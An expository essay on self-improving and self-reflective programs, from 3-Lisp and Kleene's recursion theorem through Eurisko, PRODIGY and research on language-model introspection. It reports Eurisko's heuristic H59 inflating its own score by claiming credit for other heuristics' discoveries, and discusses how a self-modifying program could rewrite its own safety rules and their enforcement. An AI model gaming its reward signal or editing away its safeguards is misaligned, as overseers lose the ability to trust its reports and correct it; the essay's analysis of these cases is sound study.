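The access premise requires a system to read and change its own control knowledge and compilation knowledge. Changing code is the easy part, since a computer demonstrated in 1948 could modify its own instructions. Programmers later used this ability to save memory. For example, a program might begin with an instruction that does nothing, followed by the steps for opening a file. After opening the file, the program would replace the first instruction with a jump past those steps, so that it never opened the file twice.

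This program changes itself, but its programmer worked out the change in advance. Nothing in the program represents what the instruction is for, so the program cannot evaluate whether a different change would be better.

### Descriptions that control what they describe

In *Computational reflection*, Maes defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself in a "causally connected" way. Her example is a program that controls a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. In a reflective system, the stored information describes the system's own reasoning. MRS had this causal connection to some extent, since a user could change how it answered questions by replacing one stored sentence.

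The connection between a system and its description of itself has to work in both directions. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1984) imagines someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what they were doing when they capsized, because a general description of themselves wouldn't help. Whatever they work out then has to change how they paddle. They also need a place to think that is far enough from the rapids to see the whole problem but close enough to see the details.

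Smith had already built these ideas into a programming language, 3-Lisp, for his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982). A 3-Lisp program can pause at any point and obtain a description of its own computation. The two main parts of this description are the environment, which lists the current values of variables, and the continuation, which describes the work that remains. The program can read and change both, then resume from the changed version.

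Maes illustrates this with a program that divides 36 by y. Before dividing, a reflective procedure looks for y in the environment and sets it to 1 if it has no value. The program returns 3 if y is 12, and 36 if y has no value.

A reflective procedure is also code, so another procedure can reflect on it, and so on without limit. Smith describes 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of processes in which each process runs the one below. Ordinary computers can still run such languages because, according to Maes, a second interpreter, written in a different language, replaces the tower and produces the same behavior.

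### What a self-description leaves out

No system can make every part of itself changeable. Maes points out that a description never contains complete information about the thing it describes, and that some kernel has to stay fixed for the system to keep running. In Genesereth's design, for example, the axioms could change but the scheduler's short loop stayed the same.

The terms of the description matter as much as its coverage. Maes compares three descriptions of a Lisp interpreter:

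- The shortest treats the interpreter as a single operation. A program that uses it can add steps before or after that operation but can't change anything inside.
- A longer one lists how the interpreter handles each kind of expression. A program can use it to change how functions find the values of their variables. But it has no term for the continuation, which the shortest description does have.
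- The most detailed one describes registers and memory addresses. It suits a program that needs to save time or memory, but it hides the interpreter's recursive structure.

A more detailed description of a system therefore doesn't always give it more useful access to itself. For example, a system could read every memory address it uses and still be unable to find its own strategy.

Making a system's description of itself easy to reason about can also conflict with making it fast to run. If the description is the same code that runs the system, it stays accurate, but the code has to be both fast and easy to reason about. A separate set of statements, such as a limit on how long an answer may take, would be easier to reason about, but the interpreter would have to work out how to comply with them. Maes considered it an open question how far such a system could be built. Lenat and colleagues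 had met the same trade-off in compilation and recommended keeping both forms.

Reflection can also make a system harder for people to understand. Maes warns that programmers can no longer tell from the original program what a reflective system will do, because the system may by then be running a different program.

### How a program can obtain its own code

Smith designed 3-Lisp to give programs access to themselves. But a program can obtain its own complete code even in a language with no such feature. It can't do this by containing a full copy of its own text, because the copy would be as long as the whole program and leave no room for anything else.

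The solution is to use one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as data. Course notes from San José State University illustrate this with an English sentence along these lines:

> Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole line. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives an example in Python:

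```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the same two lines.

In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the second recursion theorem, which shows that a program can use its own code as well as print it. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, explains it with an imaginary instruction, GetSelf, which gives a program its own code. Because of the theorem, programmers can always write as if this instruction existed.

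More exactly, suppose that a program T takes two inputs, the code of some program and some data x. Then there is a program R that takes only x and does what T would do if its first input were R's own code:

```
R(x) = T(code of R, x)
```

T might count the instructions in the code it receives, run that code on a smaller problem, or edit it. R then does the same to itself. R has three parts, which run in order:

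1. Part A outputs the code of the other two parts, B and T.
2. Part B takes this code and works out what program would output it. That program is A. B puts A's code in front and now has the complete code of R.
3. Part T receives the complete code, along with x, and does its work.

Part A doesn't need to contain its own text, because B can reconstruct that text from A's output. The method works for every T, and a program can carry it out.

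The theorem does not give self-access to programs that lack it, since someone still has to add parts A and B. Even a program that has its own complete code may not be able to predict everything that code will do. Suppose a test could always predict whether a program would answer yes to a given question. Someone could write a program that obtains its own code, applies the test to itself, and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. The test would be wrong about this program, so no such test can exist. Programs that examine themselves in this way are the standard counterexample to any method claimed to work for every program.

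### Von Neumann's threshold and the introspective program

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to extend von Neumann's argument about self-reproducing machines. Von Neumann's machine has three working parts: a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes without interpreting them, and a controller. The tape describes all three parts and, like the text in a quine, serves as both instructions and data. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine.

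Random errors in the tape can then lead to evolution. If an error changes the description of an additional part, the machine's descendants inherit the change. If it damages the description of the constructor, copier or controller, the offspring may be unable to reproduce. Von Neumann thought that above a critical size, this kind of construction could "become explosive," with machines building others more capable than themselves.

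Zhang and colleagues replace the constructor with a simulator. In each round, their program obtains its own code, simulates running it for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and outputs a changed version to run in the next round. They limit the number of steps because their version of Kleene's theorem covers only procedures that always finish. They show that, with suitable choices for the scoring and the changes, the program is equivalent to the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

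They prove that the program can eventually turn itself into any other program, and that it can change every part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. But their proof uses a version that accepts every change and goes through all possible texts until it reaches the right one. A target only 100 binary digits long could take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ changes, or around 80 trillion years at a billion changes a second. The proof also doesn't show that the program would improve.

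A program that can change all of its own code can change any safety rule that developers write into that code, as well as the code that enforces the rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an unbreakable rule must be enforced from outside, by hardware or software that the program can't modify.

Conversely, they prove that a finite system needs roughly the structure of a quine if it can deliberately make any change to any part of itself and nothing outside supplies its code. Such a system could choose to change nothing and write out the result, which would be its own complete code. It can't hold a literal copy of that code, so it must hold a description and a way to expand it, as a quine does.

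In their view, current language models fall short of this and have only "quasi-introspection." The models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but they predict their own behavior poorly, are unreliable at finding their own errors, and make only shallow changes to themselves.

### From a program that exists to systems that need it

The proof covers systems that can make any change to any part of themselves. Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that a system needs the same structure to keep improving itself without human help. This is a much stronger claim, because a system could improve for a long time by changing only some of its parts. The imaginary program that improves its database searches each night needs access to its search axioms and compiler, but could leave everything else unchanged.

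The condition about outside help is also less restrictive than it sounds. An ordinary program can read its own source code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues would count this as outside help, so they would say the program is not fully autonomous. But if the system includes the disk, nothing comes from outside, and the file is the description that the proof requires. By that standard, any computer that stores its own source code and a compiler has the self-description it needs. So the lack of one can't explain why so many self-improving agents stop making progress, at least when the parts they are improving are code.

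A neural network's weights are harder to work with. A file of weights describes the network exactly, and an agent with permission could copy or edit it. Zhang and colleagues object that the file is far too big for a language model to take in at once. Even if the whole file fit, it would be about as unhelpful to the model as registers and memory addresses alone would be to a Lisp program. The file lists billions of numbers without indicating which ones lead the model to check its work before answering.

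Zhang and colleagues also exclude random change, arguing that it leads to decline. But in their own account of von Neumann's machine, random errors produce more sophisticated machines over many generations. Random changes can lead to improvement if something selects the good ones.

A weaker requirement, which is easier to defend, is that to improve part of itself deliberately, a system needs a description of that part that connects possible changes to their effects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can have its own text, but that text may not show what a change would do.

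### Where the knowledge sits in a language-model system

In a system built around a language model, control knowledge is spread over several places. A prompt might include an instruction to make a plan first. The scaffold might run tests after each change to a program and allow three attempts to fix the program. The weights hold habits learned in training, such as trying a simpler case first.

Training can be a form of compilation. A model might solve a problem by reasoning at length, then train on the solution so it can later give nearly the same answer immediately. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "training-time amortization" when the benefit comes only after a separate round of training. Much of the knowledge about how to do this well is in the training code, which determines which solutions to keep and how long to train on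 them.

Zhang and colleagues identify four layers that current systems modify: prompts, memory, weights and scaffolds. The table adds training code as a fifth. It applies only if developers have given the system permission to use each layer, and often they have not.

| Layer | Control or compilation knowledge | What the system can read | What the system can change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
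| Prompt | Control: instructions about how to approach a task | All of it, as ordinary text | All of it, with immediate effect | Gains from self-criticism often stop after a few rounds |
| Memory | Compiled results: saved solutions and strategies | Text entries, but numerical entries are harder to interpret | Any entry, usually without training | Wrong or outdated entries, unlimited growth, leaks of private data |
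| Scaffold | Control: the order of steps, use of tools, number of attempts | All of it, as ordinary code | All of it, with effect when the new code runs | A bad edit can break the part that makes edits |
| Weights | Control: learned habits of reasoning. Also compiled skills | The numbers, but mostly not what they do | Some or all of them, through training | Loss of earlier skills, or collapse of the whole model |
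| Training code | Compilation: how to turn data and experience into weights | All of it, as ordinary code | All of it, with effect only after training | Slow and expensive tests, and results that are hard to predict |

Niu and colleagues found no general advantage in being able to update more of a model. They recommend making the smallest update that handles the expected change and, if the system will keep that update, having a way to undo it. Many of the methods they reviewed help models cope with unfamiliar kinds of data, such as corrupted images, so their advice may apply less well to improvements in reasoning.

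### Unreadable weights and readable training code

LessWrong's wiki predicted that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves, which makes sense if a system has to read its own reasoning before it can improve it. In Genesereth's language, swapping two terms turns depth-first search into breadth-first search. But nobody knows how to find two weights in a language model that would have a similar effect.

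However, a network can change its weights without reading them in this sense. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect some measure of error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Niu and colleagues describe a method called Tent that does something similar while a model is in use. It adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident, and it needs neither correct answers nor a description of how the network reasons. But a confident prediction can still be wrong, so a network that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes.

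The stronger reply to LessWrong is that a system can instead edit the training code, which is explicit. This code selects training examples, sets the size of each adjustment and determines when training stops. A one-line edit can affect every weight in the next model. In McCarthy's terms, an interesting change in behavior can have a simple description if we describe how to train the network rather than the network itself.

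This reply deals with access but makes other premises harder to satisfy, because changing training code takes more judgement and resources than changing Genesereth's axioms. Anyone who understands the axioms can work out what swapping the two terms will do, and can test it in seconds. With training code, the system may have to train a model to learn whether an edit helped, which takes time and computing power. The finished model may also have changed in ways that the tests don't measure. LessWrong's prediction is therefore reasonable if it means that the effects of a change are hard to foresee, but weak if it means that neural networks can't access the source of their own abilities.

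### Whether models can describe their own internal states

A model that could report accurately on its own reasoning might supply the description that its weights lack. But such reports are hard to interpret. A model may answer that it is uncertain only because people write similar things in similar situations. Zhang and colleagues adopt a standard that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025, which counts a self-report as introspection only if the model gets the information more reliably, or with less computation, than an outside observer could.

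Experiments that apply this kind of standard have had mixed results. Binder and colleagues (2025) asked a model to predict its own behavior in cases it had not seen, and compared it with a second model trained to predict the first model's behavior. The first model did significantly better, which suggests that it had information the second one lacked. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage in 21 models. They compared what each model said about language with the probabilities it assigned to pieces of text, and concluded that any match came from general similarities between models. In another experiment, models were no better at working out their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at working out another model's.

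Other researchers alter the network's internal state directly, so they know what state they are asking the model about. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect patterns inserted into their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The models learned to detect the patterns but could not resist their influence.

Lindsey (2026) found that advanced Claude models had some ability to adjust their internal representation of a concept. This ability depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the network layer involved. Li and colleagues (2025) found that models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

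Some results are more encouraging. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as taking more risks, and the models could accurately describe these tendencies. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found internal features that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't. Changing these features changed how often the model made things up, so at least some of a model's information about its own knowledge affects what it does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, describe an internal "J-space" that models use to monitor themselves and to reason through several steps before they answer.

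Zhang and colleagues' review gives the direction of these results but no success rates, so it is unclear whether any of these abilities is reliable enough to guide changes. The reports also lack the detail needed for control. A model may report that it tends to take risks, but control knowledge has to specify which step of reasoning comes next and when a different step would be better. For now, a system's scaffold and training code give it far better descriptions to work from than its model's self-reports do.

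## Early programs that changed their own reasoning

The competence premise is that a system can think of worthwhile changes to its own reasoning, which takes more than a good description of that reasoning. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested this premise by building programs that could read and edit much of their own control knowledge or compilation knowledge. Several improved, but a harder test is whether the first improvement helped the program make another.

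### A compiler that compiled itself

CHI was a programming assistant developed at the Kestrel Institute in California. A programmer described a program in a very high-level language called V, and CHI used stored rules about programming to turn the description into efficient code. CHI's developers wrote these rules in V too.

CHI's rule compiler turned the system's rules into code. Each rule gave a condition that held before a change and another that should hold after it. For example, a rule might replace "not not p" with "p" without specifying how to look for the two negations or build the result. The compiler had to work out those tests and actions.

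In *Knowledge-Based Programming Self-Applied* (1982), Cordell Green and Stephen Westfold used the language V to describe the rule compiler. Their description took about two pages, compared with about ten for the earlier version. Something else had to compile the new description first, but after that the compiler could compile itself. The rules it compiled also ran more efficiently.

Green and Westfold argued that a program-writing system could use new programming knowledge to speed itself up. Suppose someone gives one such system, CHI, a rule for spotting two tests that share a step, so that the compiled code performs the step only once. CHI can apply this rule to any program it writes. It can also recompile its other rules and its own rule compiler, which may then run faster.

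CHI could access its compilation knowledge and apply improvements to itself, but most of the competence came from people. Green and Westfold wrote the two-page description that CHI carried out. They reported no second round in which the improved compiler helped find an even better one. Without new rules, repeated self-compilation soon stops changing anything.

### An inference engine that plans its own work

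IDP, a reasoning system from KU Leuven in Belgium, plans part of its own inference. Its main task is model expansion, completing a partial description so that every rule holds. To make a school timetable, for example, it would start with the teachers, rooms and rules, and search for times that satisfy the rules.

Before searching, IDP sorts the user's definitions into four groups. In the timetable example, it can work out in advance which rooms are big enough for each class, because that depends only on known facts. It needs the definition of a clash during the search, because the rules forbid clashes. It can add up each teacher's hours afterward if the user wants the totals. It can ignore any definition that affects neither the search nor the answer.

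In *Meta-level Representations in the IDP Knowledge Base System*, Bogaerts, Jansen and colleagues describe writing the criteria for this sorting in IDP's own language and having IDP's engine apply them. The engine solves a small problem about how to solve the user's problem. The sorting is itself a model expansion task with definitions to sort, so the process could repeat forever. The developers prevent this by letting programmers turn sorting off for the sorting task.

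Bogaerts and colleagues acknowledge that a specialized algorithm might sort the definitions faster. They use the engine mainly because it makes the code easier to write and maintain, but they also point out that any improvement to the engine benefits every task that uses it, including the sorting. They did not measure this effect or report a second round. A faster engine would produce the same plan sooner, not a better one, because people wrote the criteria.

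### Heuristics that edit heuristics

Douglas Lenat wanted his program Eurisko to find its own improvements. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls that Lenat, his first adviser at Stanford, intended it to "grow into an arbitrarily intelligent system."

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that explored mathematics by editing short pieces of Lisp code. One piece tested whether something was a set of sets. AM replaced "set" with "list" and got a test for lists of lists, which is also a meaningful concept. But as AM built new concepts from old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and editing them rarely produced anything useful.

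In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced AM's limits to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to let the program explore heuristics too, so that it could edit them as it edited mathematical concepts.

Lenat's first attempts to have a program edit its own heuristics failed completely. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that each heuristic had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and that many of these blocks were more than a page long. Small edits to a block that size almost always broke it. Lenat gradually divided the blocks among dozens of labeled "slots." One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a slower, more careful test, and a third held instructions for defining new concepts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits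 began to produce useful heuristics.

This supports McCarthy's view that a program will find interesting changes only if its language makes them simple to describe. It also meant the language had to keep growing. Eurisko defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

Eurisko once learned rules for changing its own heuristics from a change that failed. One of its heuristics was to generalize anything that had often worked, so it tried to generalize a successful heuristic called H12 by replacing an "and" with an "or" in H12's quick test of relevance. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any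 slot. Because most of these were probably too broad, Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it did. It eventually kept the first and a variant of another.

This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, since the lesson affected Eurisko's later searches for heuristics. But it only prevented one kind of wasted effort. Even when a new heuristic was easy to write, evaluating it took a lot of work. Lenat expected testing a heuristic to take about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to find out whether the heuristic helped.

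### What Eurisko could do to its own code

Eurisko stored its main loop as a set of concepts that it could edit like any others, whereas the scheduler's loop in Genesereth's design was fixed. Eurisko's main loop worked at three levels: choosing a topic, a task within that topic, and a heuristic for that task.

The explicit loop let Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck in an infinite loop or when a supposedly quick test took longer than the careful test that followed it. Lenat had made the loop explicit so that Eurisko could improve it, but Eurisko's attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs." He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

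Eurisko did better with some smaller changes. In Lisp, the function EQUAL checks whether two things have the same contents, and a faster function, EQ, checks whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko found that EQ is a special case of EQUAL and began swapping the two in its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. The experiments also exposed a flaw that made EQUAL unnecessarily slow in that version of Lisp, and people then fixed it.

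Lenat compared a large program to a structure in "unstable equilibrium," in which almost any random change causes an error. His program Eurisko succeeded at editing code only where he had divided it into slots. Each slot held a few lines with a known format, purpose and typical running time, so Eurisko had some basis for predicting which changes would make sense.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success was in a game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player has a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about weapons, armor, fuel and so on. The battles involve little strategy, so the better design usually wins. Each ship has about 50 features with about ten possible values each, so there are around 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship.

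Lenat entered the rules by hand as 146 concepts and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko made random changes to the fleet, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain which version won. It turned these differences into heuristics to guide further changes. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes to simulate, so Eurisko could have simulated at most 39,000 battles in its 1,300 hours of computing.

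Eurisko made some discoveries gradually, such as the advantage of heavier armor and more numerous, smaller ships, and others by accident. In one battle, a fleet lost everything except a tiny lifeboat, which the enemy could not hit. Eurisko added such a ship to its fleet, then looked for a design that could destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea.

Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow, heavily armored and equipped with small weapons. Most other players brought about 20 large ships, close to the number the game's designers had calculated was best. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost 15 ships and destroyed 5, which left 81 against 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships and its opponent had one. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else involved with the program had ever played the game.

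The organizers then changed the rules, for example by banning the repairs that had made the unhittable ship valuable. Many of Eurisko's specific designs were now useless, but most of its general heuristics still applied. One was to choose solutions that are nearly extreme, such as 96 ships when the limit is 100. Eurisko used this heuristic to quickly design a ship with almost no defenses, which decided the 1982 final and won it the tournament again.

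So knowledge from the first search helped Eurisko design fleets in the second, but Lenat did not report that it helped Eurisko find better heuristics. He also did not compare the second search with one that started without the old heuristics, so it is unclear how much time they saved.

In terms of the six premises, Lenat supplied much of the judgement. About every 12 hours of machine time, he removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Eurisko found the unusual designs, while Lenat recognized the value of some it had overlooked and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

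### A heuristic that took credit for others' work

Eurisko gave each heuristic a score for its worth, up to about 1,000, based partly on what it had helped discover. H59, an early heuristic that Eurisko wrote, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it scored so well. He eventually found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

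This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code, including any safeguards Lenat added. He finally put a small amount of code at a protected level that the rest of the program could not change. Decades later, Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the rules a self-modifying program must not break should be kept where the program cannot change them.

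Another heuristic, part of what Lenat called an "ill-advised experiment," was a rule to eliminate every heuristic that Eurisko had written. This rule was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which kept it from removing the rest.

### How far did Eurisko get?

Eurisko's results varied widely by subject. In simulations of evolution, it learned heuristics about which changes to an animal worked well together, such as being worse at fighting and better at detecting predators. When these heuristics guided the changes, the simulated animals improved quickly, whereas random changes brought almost no progress. In computer chip design, about one in every 500 plausible devices it generated was useful.

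Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. One of its general discoveries was that if a program will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Lenat noted that Eurisko would have run better if it had started with this piece of compilation knowledge, but he did not measure how much faster it ran afterward.

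Lenat and Brown's work suggests why progress slowed. AM had worked well because Lisp expresses many mathematical ideas briefly, so a small edit to the code often gave another sensible idea. For other subjects, someone had to create a language with the same property. As a program moves into new areas, its language has to change too, or its edits will produce nonsense again. Eurisko could add slots, but in 1983 Lenat was still looking for better ways to discover the right ones. He later began Cyc, the collection of common-sense facts, originally to give Eurisko more general knowledge.

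In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase wrote that despite the promise of Lenat's program AM, "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared." He credited Lenat with an unusually serious attempt to explain the program's problems, at a time when researchers often left such problems unexamined after a few successful examples.

The results were also hard for anyone else to check. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post, complained that Lenat had never released the source code and that, as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed his findings. After reading Lenat's papers, the author couldn't work out what the main loop looked like.

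The code turned up after Lenat's death in 2023. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, it had been in a Stanford archive all along, protected by a password. A programmer known as seveno4 ran it "with almost no changes" and published it, with instructions, in a repository called *EURISKO*. This confirms that the program existed and can run, but replicating the fleet design would also require someone to make the choices Lenat made each morning. The tournament wins are less doubtful because other players saw them. It is still uncertain how well Eurisko would have done by itself.

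### When more knowledge makes a reasoner slower

Even if every heuristic a program learns is correct, learning can slow it down, because the program has to keep checking which heuristics apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, concluded that control knowledge is worthwhile only if its total benefits exceed the total cost of checking whether it is relevant. Researchers call this the utility problem. Steven Minton used the following formula to decide whether a rule was worth keeping:

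```
utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost
```

The average saving is the time the rule saves when it applies, the frequency is how often it applies when the program checks it, and the matching cost is the time each check takes.

Suppose one rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, but it applies only once in 50 checks, and each check takes 5 milliseconds. It saves an average of 4 milliseconds per check, so its utility is −1 and the program is better off without it. A second rule saves only 20 milliseconds but applies half the time and takes 1 millisecond to check, so its utility is 9. If the program learned 500 rules like the first one, and their effects simply added up, it would lose half a second on average every time it checked them all.

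The first rule might still be worth keeping if the program could simplify its conditions. If a check took 2 milliseconds, the rule's utility would rise to 2. Better compilation can therefore make control knowledge useful when it would otherwise slow the program down.

Minton tested these ideas on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned its own control rules. At each step, PRODIGY chose a line of search to continue, a goal to pursue, an action to use and the objects to use it on. It learned by proving why a choice had turned out well or badly, then keeping only the facts used in the proof.

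Suppose a robot has to build a tower with block A on block B and block B on block C. If it puts A on B first, it will have to remove A before it can lift B. The proof of this doesn't mention the blocks' colors, so the program can learn a general rule to build from the bottom up.

In *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, reviewed by Zito-Wolf (1991), Minton tested the PRODIGY program on several hundred problems that involved stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY simplified each new search-control rule, monitored it in use, and discarded it if using it took more time than it saved. Only about 20 percent of the rules survived, but they made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, almost as fast as it was with rules that people had written. Both simplifying and discarding rules were essential to this result.

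Zito-Wolf expected the reduction in search to grow exponentially as problems got longer, because a good control rule removes options at every step, but Minton's results did not clearly show this. PRODIGY was also sensitive to the order and choice of its training problems, and learned its best rules from simple ones. Because it kept only what it could prove, it could never learn anything that its existing knowledge didn't already imply. For example, it could learn to use a theory of blocks better, but not discover that the theory was wrong.

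Judging a rule's utility is also difficult, because rules affect each other. If two rules eliminate the same dead end, each may look valuable alone, but a program that has one gains nothing from adding the other. Zito-Wolf identified another weakness in PRODIGY's monitoring, which could credit useless rules with some of the savings that better rules produced, a milder and accidental version of what H59 did.

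It is unclear which kinds of rules are most useful. In Minton's tests, most of the useful ones came from failures and conflicts between goals, not from successes. Oren Etzioni suggested that proofs of success often produce poor control rules because they tend to be recursive, meaning they apply the same reasoning repeatedly. But *COMPOSER*, which compared several methods of choosing rules, reported results that "cast doubt" on the value of nonrecursive control knowledge.

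Minton's tests of PRODIGY had one round of learning. The program learned new rules in the first phase, discarded bad ones in the second, and solved test problems in the third without learning more. The rules made PRODIGY plan faster, but the results give no evidence that they made it better at learning rules.

Soar, another general problem-solving program, had a more extreme version of the utility problem. When Soar got stuck, it treated the difficulty as a smaller problem, solved it, and stored the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so that it wouldn't have to solve the same problem again. But some chunks took longer to check than the original problem had taken to solve.

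For example, a program might find a route of ten roads between two towns and learn a rule that if ten roads connect any town to a destination, it should take the first of them. The rule records only the connections between towns, so if three roads lead out of every town, a simple check of it might have to consider 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes. The original search might have considered only a few, because it used control knowledge to pick out promising roads.

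*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* calls this the "expensive-rule problem." One remedy is to ban conditions that can match in many ways, but the program may then need many narrow rules in place of one general one. That work aims to keep a single round of learning from doing harm. A second round could make matters worse, because a rule that is slow to match also slows the problem solving that produces later rules.

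### Deciding what is worth thinking about

Minton's formula compares the costs and benefits of a rule. Russell and Wefald made the same comparison for individual steps of reasoning. In Russell's description, a program should do whatever computation it expects to improve its final decision the fastest. Put simply:

```
value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the time
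```

Suppose a chess program scores one move at 50 and another at 45. Spending one second examining the lower-scored move more closely has a 20 percent chance of raising its score to 60, in which case the program would switch moves and gain 10 points. Otherwise the score would fall slightly, and the program would keep its original choice and gain nothing. The expected improvement is therefore 2 points. If a second of thinking time is worth 1 point, the computation has a net value of 1 point, and the program should do it.

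If the first move had scored 70, neither result would change the program's choice, so the computation would waste time even though it would make one of the scores more accurate. The program should stop computing and move when no available computation has a positive value.

Russell reports that this method controlled the search of game-playing programs very well, without anyone designing a search algorithm for the purpose. He thinks people do something similar when they learn a game. Programmers had needed separate algorithms for two-player games, three-player games and games with dice, whereas a person can learn all of them without new instructions on how to think.

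Estimating the value of a computation is also a computation, so a program that first estimated whether each estimate was worth making would face an infinite regress. Russell and Wefald avoided this by using simple estimates that take little computation, which the program makes without first reasoning about whether to make them. The program considers one computation at a time, as if it would have to act immediately afterward, and predicts the result from past experience.

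This shortcut can lead to mistakes. Suppose the second chess move has two apparent weaknesses, and the program would choose it only if both were harmless. Examining either weakness alone would not change the decision, so each computation appears worthless, even if examining both would be worth the time.

Russell also offers a more fundamental answer, bounded optimality. A real machine has limited speed and memory, so it can run only a finite number of programs. For a given range of situations, at least one of them has the best average performance. The goal is to find such a program, which may reason about its own reasoning a great deal or not at all. It doesn't have to justify each step while it runs, and this avoids the regress, although someone still has to find the program.

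Bounded optimality also implies a limit on self-improvement. Once a machine is running the best program for its situation, no change to its code can improve its average performance. Further gains have to come from better hardware or a different range of problems.

The game-playing programs used their improved metareasoning to choose moves. Russell does not describe any program that then used it to improve its metareasoning further.

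## Why a compiler that compiles itself stops improving

The early programs give little support to the self-application premise, which requires a system to use each improvement to search for the next. A compiler that compiles itself seems to meet the premise, since it makes programs faster and is itself a program.

Suppose a programmer writes a new optimizing compiler and compiles it with an old compiler that does no optimizing. Programs always run twice as fast when compiled with the new compiler as with the old one. The new compiler takes 100 seconds to compile its own source code, and the result is a copy of itself that runs twice as fast. This copy compiles the same source code in 50 seconds. The next copy is identical to the one that made it, so it and every later copy also take 50 seconds, not 25.

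The reason is that compiling changes how fast a program runs but not what it outputs. The slow and fast copies of the compiler therefore turn the same source code into the same machine code:

```
slow copy(source) = fast copy
fast copy(source) = slow copy(source) = fast copy
```

The fast copy finishes sooner, but it applies the same optimizations as the slow copy. The process has reached a fixed point, so repeating it changes nothing.

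In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared the compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond, and spends the $500 of interest each year. The person's income rises to $100,500 and stays there. It would keep growing only if the person kept reinvesting.

He also suggested testing for a strong feedback loop by adding to what the process has accumulated and seeing whether it then progresses faster. A computer ten times as fast would let the compiler finish in 5 seconds, but the output would be the same program. Yudkowsky guessed that chip design would also do badly on this test. He thought that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, their chips might double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel, and one reader objected that designing chips depends on simulations that need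 powerful computers.

Yampolskiy used hypothetical figures to describe a compiler that gains perhaps 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and soon nothing. In the simple case above, the second gain would be zero. A small second gain is possible if the compiler works on its own output instead of the original source code, because one simplification can expose another.

### Futamura's three projections

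A more elaborate kind of self-application also reaches a fixed point. It uses a specializer, a program that does whatever work it can in advance (partial evaluation). *Metacomputations and Program-Based Knowledge Representation* (Khudobakhshov, 2013) sets out three results about specializers, called the Futamura projections after the computer scientist who discovered the idea.

Suppose a program p takes two inputs, x and y, and the specializer receives p and x. It produces a new program that needs only y and gives the same answer as p:

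```
spec(p, x)(y) = p(x, y)
```

For a small example, take a language with two instructions: D doubles a number and I increases it by one. The program DDI turns 5 into 10, then 20, then 21. An interpreter for this language takes a program and a number:

```
int(program, n):
    for each letter in program:
        if the letter is D: n = n * 2
        if the letter is I: n = n + 1
    return n
```

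To run DDI, the interpreter performs six tests and three arithmetic operations. The tests depend only on the letters, so the specializer can do them in advance.

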